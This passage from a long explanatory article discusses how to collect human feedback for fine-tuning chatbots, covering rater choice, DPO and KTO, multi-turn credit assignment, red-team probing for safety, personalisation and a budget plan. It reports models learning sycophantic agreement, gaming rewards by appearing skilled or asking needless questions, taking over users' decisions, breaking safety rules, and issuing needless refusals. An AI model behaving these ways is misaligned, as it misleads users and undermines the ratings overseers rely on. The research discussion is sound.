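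Separating the jobs also loses information. The user may have left out the rent because a relative is lending them the premises, which makes the warning useless to them. The observer can't know this unless the user adds a note. An observer may also mistake warmth for flattery when the user needed encouragement and already knew the risks.

For single questions, the loss may be acceptable. A team can ask users to write prompts with a note about their purpose, then send the responses to several observers. In longer conversations, though, the user can't continue until someone has chosen a response. A team can handle this in three ways, each with a drawback.

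| Design | Who chooses the response that continues the conversation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A second person watches the chat | The observer, at every turn | Two people are busy for the whole conversation, and the participant has to wait |
| The participant chooses, and observers judge the same pairs later | The participant | The earlier turns still reflect the participant's taste |
| The participant sees one response per turn | Nobody | Observers judge alternatives that the participant never saw |

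A 9-minute conversation takes at least 18 minutes of paid time if a second person watches it. The observer also has to be online at the same time as the participant, which removes one of the main advantages of transcript rating.

If the participant chooses between responses during the chat and observers judge the same pairs later, the chat runs as usual and the team gets two labels for each pair. But if the participant chose the flattering response at turn 1, all the later responses continue from a conversation in which the model has already flattered them. The observers can reject further flattery but can't undo the first choice.

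Showing the participant only one response per turn avoids this selection. After the conversation, the current model writes a second response to each message, and observers compare it with the original. The conversation moves at normal speed and resembles ordinary use. The team should hide the participant's next message from observers, because it can reveal whether the original response worked, and there is no such reaction to the second response. This design seems the most practical way to keep participants' preferences out of the labels for long conversations.

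### The same conversations judged by both groups

To measure how much the choice of rater matters, researchers would need to have participants and observers judge the same pairs of responses in the same contexts. The ratings Numaya and colleagues collected come closest to this, but they cover 96 whole conversations and don't record whether the users' claims were correct.

In a better experiment, participants in an ordinary live chat could choose between two responses at each turn. Before seeing either response, they would write a note about what they want and how sure they are of any claim they make. One group of observers would then judge each pair without the note, and another group would judge each pair with it. If the note brings observers' choices much closer to participants', missing context explains part of the difference between them.

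Some participants should judge their own pairs again a few days later. In the three-day retest described earlier, people repeated their choice only 68% of the time. If observers match participants 65% of the time and participants match themselves 68%, there is little disagreement beyond the participants' own inconsistency.

To measure sycophancy, specialists who don't know which response won would check the users' claims and mark which response agrees more with the user. The team would then compare how often participants and observers chose the more agreeable response when the claim was wrong. If δ is the difference between the two rates and d is the share of pairs where the two judgments differ, the number of pairs needed is about

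n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d - δ²))²/δ²

Suppose participants choose the more agreeable response 59% of the time and observers choose it 52% of the time. Then δ is 0.07, and if the two judgments are otherwise unrelated, d is about 0.50. The experiment needs about 790 pairs in which the user is wrong and one response is more agreeable. If the responses are equally agreeable in 40% of pairs, about 1,320 pairs with wrong claims must be collected, and more if many come from the same conversations.

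Ordinary chats may contain too few wrong claims, so the team could select participants who hold a common misconception and invite them to discuss it. Asking people to pretend to believe something false wouldn't work as well, because they would have no real belief to defend.

The team could also train a separate reward model on each group's choices in this data, then use each reward model to fine-tune a copy of the same language model. New users who hold mistaken beliefs would then talk with both versions, and specialists would count how often each version corrected them.

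## Choosing a feedback format for a fine-tuning goal

The fine-tuning goal helps a team decide who should judge, but the training method limits the form those judgments can take. A team with only thumbs-up clicks can't use a method that needs paired comparisons, and a team with a single rating for a whole conversation needs a method that can divide that rating among the turns.

### Pairs, thumbs and scores

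Preference pairs can train a reward model or go straight into DPO. A reward model takes an extra step, but the team can reuse it to score new responses and filter doubtful data. DPO works directly on the language model's own probabilities. For each pair it minimises

loss = -log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) - β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

Here y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy.

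At the start of DPO training, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. It falls by the same amount if the probability of the chosen response drops to a half of its starting value and that of the rejected one to an eighth. The loss depends only on the ratio between these two changes, so DPO can make a good response less likely as long as it reduces the probability of the bad one by a larger factor.

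A thumb up or down rates a single response, with no second response to compare it with. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for such data called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the reference point is roughly how far the model's responses in general have drifted from those of its starting version. A response with a thumb up counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than that. The model therefore can't make progress by changing all its responses at once, and has to learn what distinguishes the good ones.

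In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. To check whether KTO was benefiting from paired responses in its training data, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt from a public dataset, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so it is safest to conclude that KTO did about as well as DPO.

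Those labels still came from a preference dataset, and clicks in a real product are messier. When Liu and colleagues applied KTO to users' praise and complaints, the results were mixed. KTO solves the format problem, but the developer still has to deal with unrepresentative clicks.

KTO can correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the examples so that the total weight of the good ones is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 9,000 thumbs-up and 5,000 thumbs-down ratings, each thumbs-down would count 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as each thumbs-up.

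KTO can also use preference pairs, by treating the chosen response as good and the rejected one as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when the pairs contain few errors and contradictions, and KTO when they contain many. KTO largely ignores examples that are far out of line with what the model has learned. Many of these are mislabelled, but some are just difficult, and the model fails to learn from them.

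Scores suit regression, which trains a reward model to predict the score a rater would give, usually by minimising the squared error. A score of 2 out of 5 can also show that the better of two responses was still poor, which a pairwise comparison cannot. Lambert describes one common way to turn scores into pairs, by matching a prompt's highest-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one. However, converted scores produced comparatively weak reward models in the HelpSteer2 experiments, so a team that knows it wants pairs should collect comparisons directly.

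### One verdict on a whole conversation

Suppose a chatbot helps a participant write to their landlord. Its second response gives the wrong date for the first complaint, its fourth corrects the date, and the participant rates the conversation a success. That rating doesn't show which response introduced the error and which corrected it. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for deciding how much of an overall rating to attribute to each response.

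The simplest solution gives every turn equal credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes a standard version, in which the model holds several conversations that start from the same request. Each gets a result R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and then

A = (R - average R of the group)/standard deviation of R in the group

If two of eight conversations succeed, A is about 1.7 for those two and -0.6 for the other six. Training makes every response in the successful conversations more likely, including the one with the wrong date. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, A is zero everywhere and the model learns nothing from them.

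In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) have a judge choose between two whole conversations. A second model learns to estimate, at each turn, how likely the judge is to prefer the conversation, and a response earns credit if it raises that estimate. The researchers argue that judging single turns can mislead. A direct answer usually looks better than a question, but the question may be better if the chatbot doesn't have enough information, and a rater can't tell until the user has replied.

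One experiment compared training methods using a simulated teacher and a simulated student who had a preferred way of learning. Training on whole conversations beat two rival methods, one that used judgments of two responses at a single turn and one that played both responses through to the end of the conversation before judging. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the best version of whole-conversation training won over 90% of comparisons against a teacher trained on single-turn judgments.

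The result supports judging whole conversations when a skill takes several turns, but it is weak evidence about human raters. A large language model, Gemini Ultra, made all the judgments, both in training and in the final comparison. A person reading two long conversations would probably give noisier verdicts, and noise matters more when one verdict covers ten or more responses. The teacher models were also small, even for 2024.

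More recent methods add information about individual turns. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MT-GRPO, which credits an early turn both for its own quality, such as a useful web search, and for the final result. *EIBench* (2026) covers conversations about emotions and rewards each turn according to how a simulated user's state changes. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* keeps a verified final result and adds credit based on the user's reactions.

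Comparing several alternatives at every turn would be more exact, but the number of conversations grows too fast. Four alternatives at each of six turns produce 4,096 conversations. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support, therefore combines a score for the current response with the scores that follow it.

Most of this work relies on simulated users or automatic scores, but it suggests that teams collecting human feedback should ask about individual turns as well as the final verdict. A participant who has just marked a conversation as a failure could click on the response where it went wrong. This takes a few seconds and removes much of the guesswork from training.

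### Quality and tone of single answers

If the goal is to improve the quality of single answers, a good default is to have several observers compare pairs of responses to stored prompts from real users. InstructGPT and the HelpSteer datasets show that this kind of data works. Nobody has shown that observers provide better training data than participants for this goal, but using observers is more practical because reading costs less than chatting and the team can get a second opinion.

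Tone is harder to judge on someone else's behalf. A short reply may seem efficient to one user and cold to another, so some of the people who wrote the prompts should judge the responses too. If they often disagree with the observers about tone but not about quality, the team can collect tone judgments from the prompt writers and quality judgments from the observers.

Two simple additions make pairwise comparisons more informative. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues used both to train the reward model for Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot from DeepMind (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They added a random response from another conversation to each comparison, so that the model learned to give off-topic answers lower scores. Raters could also mark all the responses as poor, and training then pushed those responses' scores below zero.

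The main risk is that the model learns to write long, heavily formatted answers. The training method can also make answers longer. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that when a model hadn't first been fine-tuned on example answers, DPO made its responses much longer and prone to rambling, while KTO kept them about the same length. A team should compare response lengths before and after training, even if it has already corrected for length in the judgments.

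### Clarifying questions and consistency

A single response can't show whether a chatbot will later contradict itself. The chatbots that Finch and colleagues tested contradicted themselves, contradicted the user or repeated themselves in about 5% of responses. If such faults occur independently, a 15-response conversation has a 54% chance of containing at least one, while an observer who judges one random response has only a 5% chance of seeing one. Current models make fewer of these mistakes in short chats, but the same calculation applies to rare faults in long ones.

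For these skills, participants should hold complete conversations and give a verdict at the end. Observers should then mark specific faults in each response, such as a contradiction or an ignored question. Such marks worked best in Finch and colleagues' tests, and they recommend using them alongside one overall rating. The marks also show which turn was at fault, information that a final verdict lacks.

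Observers need practice to apply such labels in the same way. Finch and colleagues wrote three training conversations for each labelling task, full of good and bad examples. After each one, the software showed the observer every label that differed from the researchers', with an explanation. The third conversation was the entrance test, and for most tasks an observer passed if they made mistakes on no more than two turns.

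Clarifying questions need different treatment, because whether a question is a strength or a fault depends on what follows. Suppose someone asks when to prune a rose, and the chatbot asks which kind of rose it is. The user has to take an extra turn, which is worthwhile only if the answer changes the advice. An observer who sees the rest of the conversation can check whether it did. For the same reason, it makes sense to ask participants at the end whether each question was necessary.

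The main risk is rewarding the model for appearing to have the skill. If participants like being asked about their needs, the model may learn to ask several questions before every answer. A final verdict limits this somewhat, since users who wanted a quick answer will rate the conversation lower. The evidence for fault labels comes from human judgments of old chatbots, and the evidence for training on whole conversations comes from AI judges, so the combination still needs a pilot study.

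### Factual and expert accuracy

If the goal is accuracy, a team should use transcript raters with relevant training, pay them for the time they spend checking facts, and ask them about correctness separately from style. Raters who are only asked to pick the better response can choose an incorrect one over a correct one because it is more pleasant to read.

Raters can check a response faster when they see the evidence for it. Sparrow could search the web and display the passage it had used. Raters compared four responses, two with evidence and two without. They first said whether the question called for a search, then whether each response with evidence was plausible and whether the passage supported it. Raters judged 78% of the best model's answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported, compared with 61% for an earlier version that searched at every turn and had no training on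 these judgments.

An answer supported by a web page can still be false, because the page may be wrong. Glaese and colleagues suspect that convincing search results were one reason Sparrow kept breaking its rules against medical advice and stereotypes. They also acknowledge that raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether a passage supported a claim. Showing sources therefore helps non-specialists check whether an answer matches its source, but only a specialist can judge whether the source is reliable.

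Developers don't need people to choose the better response when a program can check the answer. Lambert explains that in mathematics, a correct solution can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Pairs for precise instructions are just as easy to make. For example, to teach a model to start every sentence of a poem with G, a developer can generate one poem with that instruction and one without it, then use the first as the chosen response to the full request.

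The recommendation to use specialists rests mostly on reasoning. It would be easy to test by having specialists and ordinary raters judge the same answers, some with planted errors, and training a separate reward model on each group's judgments.

### Safety

People who try to make a model misbehave find problems that ordinary conversations rarely reveal. But they aren't the best judges of whether they succeeded, because they know what they were aiming for and may be pleased to have achieved it. In a two-stage design, participants probe the model in live chat, and several observers who took no part in the chats then label the transcripts.

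Sparrow shows how to run the first stage. Its developers wrote 23 short rules, such as not making threatening statements and not claiming to have feelings. Each participant received one rule, tried to make the model break it, and then said whether it had. Assigning one rule at a time let the team direct participants to the model's weak spots and kept their judgments simple. The team used the answers to train a model that estimates the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule.

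Glaese and colleagues trained a second reward model on ordinary preferences and used both reward models in fine-tuning. When they trained only on preferences, people liked the responses much more, but the model broke more rules. The model fine-tuned with both broke a rule in 8% of probing conversations. They also point out that many of the people who gave preferences had never worked on the rules and may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke them. This is a strong argument for collecting helpfulness and safety judgments separately.

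In this task, participants judged their own conversations. Google's chatbot LaMDA came closer to the two-stage design because its developers had the transcripts labelled separately.

Research on agreement supports the second stage. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had reviewers rate a sample of conversations that participants had already rated after probing the model. Participants and reviewers agreed only modestly on whether the model had behaved badly. A developer that relied on the participants' ratings would have trained on many labels that other people dispute.

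Using several observers helps most when violations are rare. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 8% of conversations, and an observer recognises 90% of violations but also wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations. Then only 44% of the conversations one observer flags contain real violations. If three observers decide by majority vote and make independent mistakes, the figure rises to 75%. Real observers tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

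A majority vote doesn't suit every rule. If a remark offends most members of a small group and few others, three randomly chosen raters will usually vote that it is safe. In 2023, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues published DICES, a dataset in which more than 100 people judged the safety of each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. They collected that many ratings to show how judgments vary with people's backgrounds, which three ratings per conversation can't show. A team should store the individual ratings and recruit more raters from the groups that a rule is meant to protect.

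In HH-RLHF's harm probing, the conversation continued from the more harmful response, so the data lacked thoughtful refusals. If the participant sees only one normal response per turn, as in the design for avoiding sycophancy, the transcripts will include refusals and participants' replies to them. Observers can then compare a curt refusal with a more helpful one.

Working with sensitive material can distress raters. Sparrow's team limited the amount of data it collected on sensitive topics and let raters skip rules without penalty. The team ended up with less data on those rules, and several of them, including the rules against insults and stereotypes, showed no improvement. A team can assign sensitive rules to more people, so that each person sees less of the material but the team still collects enough data.

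### Personal preferences and differing values

People want different things from the same model. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users from their conversations. About 50% wanted full, informative responses, 36% wanted concise ones, and the rest had no clear preference. If all these users rated the same pair of responses, one long and one short, and the data didn't record who they were, a reward model would score the longer response 0.33 points higher. Training against it would push the language model towards longer answers for everyone, including the 36% who wanted concise ones.

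Changing the training method doesn't help when people contradict each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that KTO with equal weights moves towards what the majority prefers. DPO can end up favouring the minority's response if the starting model strongly favoured it and the majority is small. Neither result is a fair compromise, so the data has to include who gave each judgment, and the model needs some information about the person it is talking to.

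The best judge of style and other personal preferences is the user, over many conversations. If the training context includes a description of the user, as in the work of Jin and colleagues, the same response can be preferred for one person but not for another. A form that users fill in would be a more transparent source for this description than their earlier conversations.

Personalisation is easy to overdo. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had language models infer facts about users from real conversations, choose the relevant ones and write personalised responses. People judged these responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases. The models often mistook a single request for a lasting trait, for example inferring that someone was learning French because they had asked for a translation. They marked 20–40% more facts as relevant than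 people did. However, the conversations came from existing datasets, so the judges were probably strangers who had to guess what the user would like.

A profile can also make a model more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching description of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A team that trains on personal preferences should therefore include test questions in which the user is wrong, and check that the model still corrects the user, even if the profile changes the style of the correction.

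Feedback on values needs to come from a broader group of raters than feedback on style. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held several conversations, some on topics of their choice and others about values or controversial subjects. Each score is linked to the rater's survey, so researchers can see who likes a response as well as how many people do.

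In PRISM, few people judged the same responses, so a difference between two countries may reflect what people talked about. Community Alignment had more people judge the same responses by using set prompts, for which each person chose among four responses. It had found that people's preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models did. Raters can't express a different outlook if all four responses share the same one, so Community Alignment had the model write a set of responses that deliberately differed.

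Combining PRISM's survey with Community Alignment's shared prompts would make sense. There is solid evidence that people's preferences differ. How to train one model on conflicting values is partly an ethical question, and the feedback format can only keep the conflict visible in the data.

### Success at a real task

Even an accurate model can fail to help the people who use it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with about 1,300 people, who read a description of a medical problem and had to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. When language models received the description directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than a control group that used whatever they normally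 would.

Part of the problem was that participants left out important details. The models also often mentioned a relevant condition that the participant didn't include in their final answer. An observer who rates single responses would miss both failures, since each response may be reasonable given what the user wrote. The models dated from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a team can find out only by repeating the test with people.

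If the goal is a model that helps people complete tasks, participants should carry out the task, and the team should record whether they succeeded, for example by making the correct decision, repairing an appliance or producing code that runs. The team should also record how satisfied participants were, to find cases where people liked help that didn't work. The team can then use the result in training as a rating of the whole conversation.

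The experiment strongly supports testing with real users. It is reasonable to expect that training on the results will fix the problem, but this is not yet established. Results are slow to collect and depend on luck and the participant's skill. Tasks should be hard enough that some people fail and easy enough that some succeed, since a task that always has the same result provides no signal. A model may also learn to raise its success rate by taking over decisions that users should make themselves, so observers should read a sample of the successful conversations.

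### The recommendations in one table

| Goal | Judgments to collect | Training method | Main risk | What the advice rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and tone of single answers | Observers compare pairs, and some prompt writers judge tone | Reward model or DPO | Long, heavily formatted answers | Experiments for pairs, reasoning for who should judge |
| Clarifying and consistency | Participants give a final verdict, observers label faults in each response | Multi-turn method with turn-level credit | Too many questions | Experiments with old chatbots and AI judges |
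| Factual and expert accuracy | Specialists check claims with sources in view, programs check what they can | Pairs of correct and incorrect answers | False claims with convincing sources | Mostly reasoning |
| Safety | Participants probe, several observers label each transcript | Separate reward model for rules | Needless refusals, and votes that hide minority views | Experiments for separate rules, agreement data and reasoning for several observers |
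| Personal preferences and values | Many identified participants judge varied responses | DPO or reward model with information about the user | Sycophancy, and majority taste for everyone | Data on how people differ, reasoning for the format |
| Success at a real task | Participants do the task, the team records the result | Multi-turn method with the result as reward | Few and noisy results | An experiment for testing with people, reasoning for training |

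The table omits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a deployed product because they fit no goal especially well. They are cheap and plentiful, so they can help a team find topics where users are unhappy. A team can also train on them with KTO, but only alongside a signal that doesn't depend on users' approval.

### A plan for 300 hours of live chat

Suppose a team wants a more consistent and safer assistant and can pay for 300 hours of live chat. At 8.08 minutes per conversation, the figure from the timing comparison, the team can collect about 2,230 conversations. If three observers then rate each conversation, at 2.81 minutes per rating, the ratings take about 313 more hours. At $20 an hour, wages for the 613 hours come to about $12,300.

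| Conversations | Live hours | Observer hours | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 ordinary tasks | 215 | 225 | Train on final verdicts, check for faults |
| 400 safety probes | 54 | 56 | Train a model to recognise broken rules |
| 230 held back | 31 | 32 | Test the reward models |

Before an ordinary conversation, the participant writes down what they want to achieve. Afterwards, they say whether they achieved it, rate the conversation and click on the worst response. Observers read the participant's goal and rate the conversation without seeing the participant's assessment. When the participant and observers disagree, someone should reread the transcript, because the participant may have enjoyed flattery or the observers may have missed something the participant needed.

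The 230 held-back conversations should come from participants who appear nowhere else in the data, so that the team can use them to test whether the reward models work for new people. To test whether the fine-tuned assistant is better, the team needs fresh conversations with both versions, because the old assistant wrote all the responses in the held-back set.

Finch and colleagues limited each student to 18 conversations. With the same limit, this plan needs at least 124 participants. The timings come from small talk with fast chatbots, so a pilot should measure how long people take with the team's own model and tasks.

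The 1,600 verdicts are few compared with the 162,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, so the team should use them to adjust an existing reward model. The plan also provides no preference pairs, because each participant sees only one response per turn.

The team can free up time to collect preference pairs by asking observers for fewer ratings. If it requests a third rating only when the first two disagree, and that happens in 40% of conversations, it saves about 63 hours. Assuming each comparison takes a minute, that is enough time for about 3,760 comparisons. The current model would write a second response at turns that someone has marked as weak, and observers would compare it with the original. The team would then use these pairs for DPO.

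AI raters could take over part of the observers' work, starting with faults visible in the text, such as contradictions and repetition. To test them, the team can have a language model rate all 2,230 conversations and have three people rate a random 300, which takes about 42 hours. If the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other on a given label, it can apply that label to the rest. The team should repeat the check whenever the assistant or the AI rater changes.

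The instructions for an AI rater need testing too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that emphasised values they thought likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. They used each set of instructions to train a small model, and did the same with a matching set that played down the same value. Models trained with the first kind of instructions agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those trained with the second. An instruction to reward empathy should therefore come with one to reward necessary corrections.

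AI raters are least suitable for judgments that depend on the user. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges gave personalised responses inflated scores that matched people's preferences poorly, and reward models trained on human ratings of such responses did only modestly well. In the medical experiment, tests with simulated patients did not predict how real people would do. In this plan, it therefore makes sense to save money on the 313 observer hours and keep the 300 hours of live chat.
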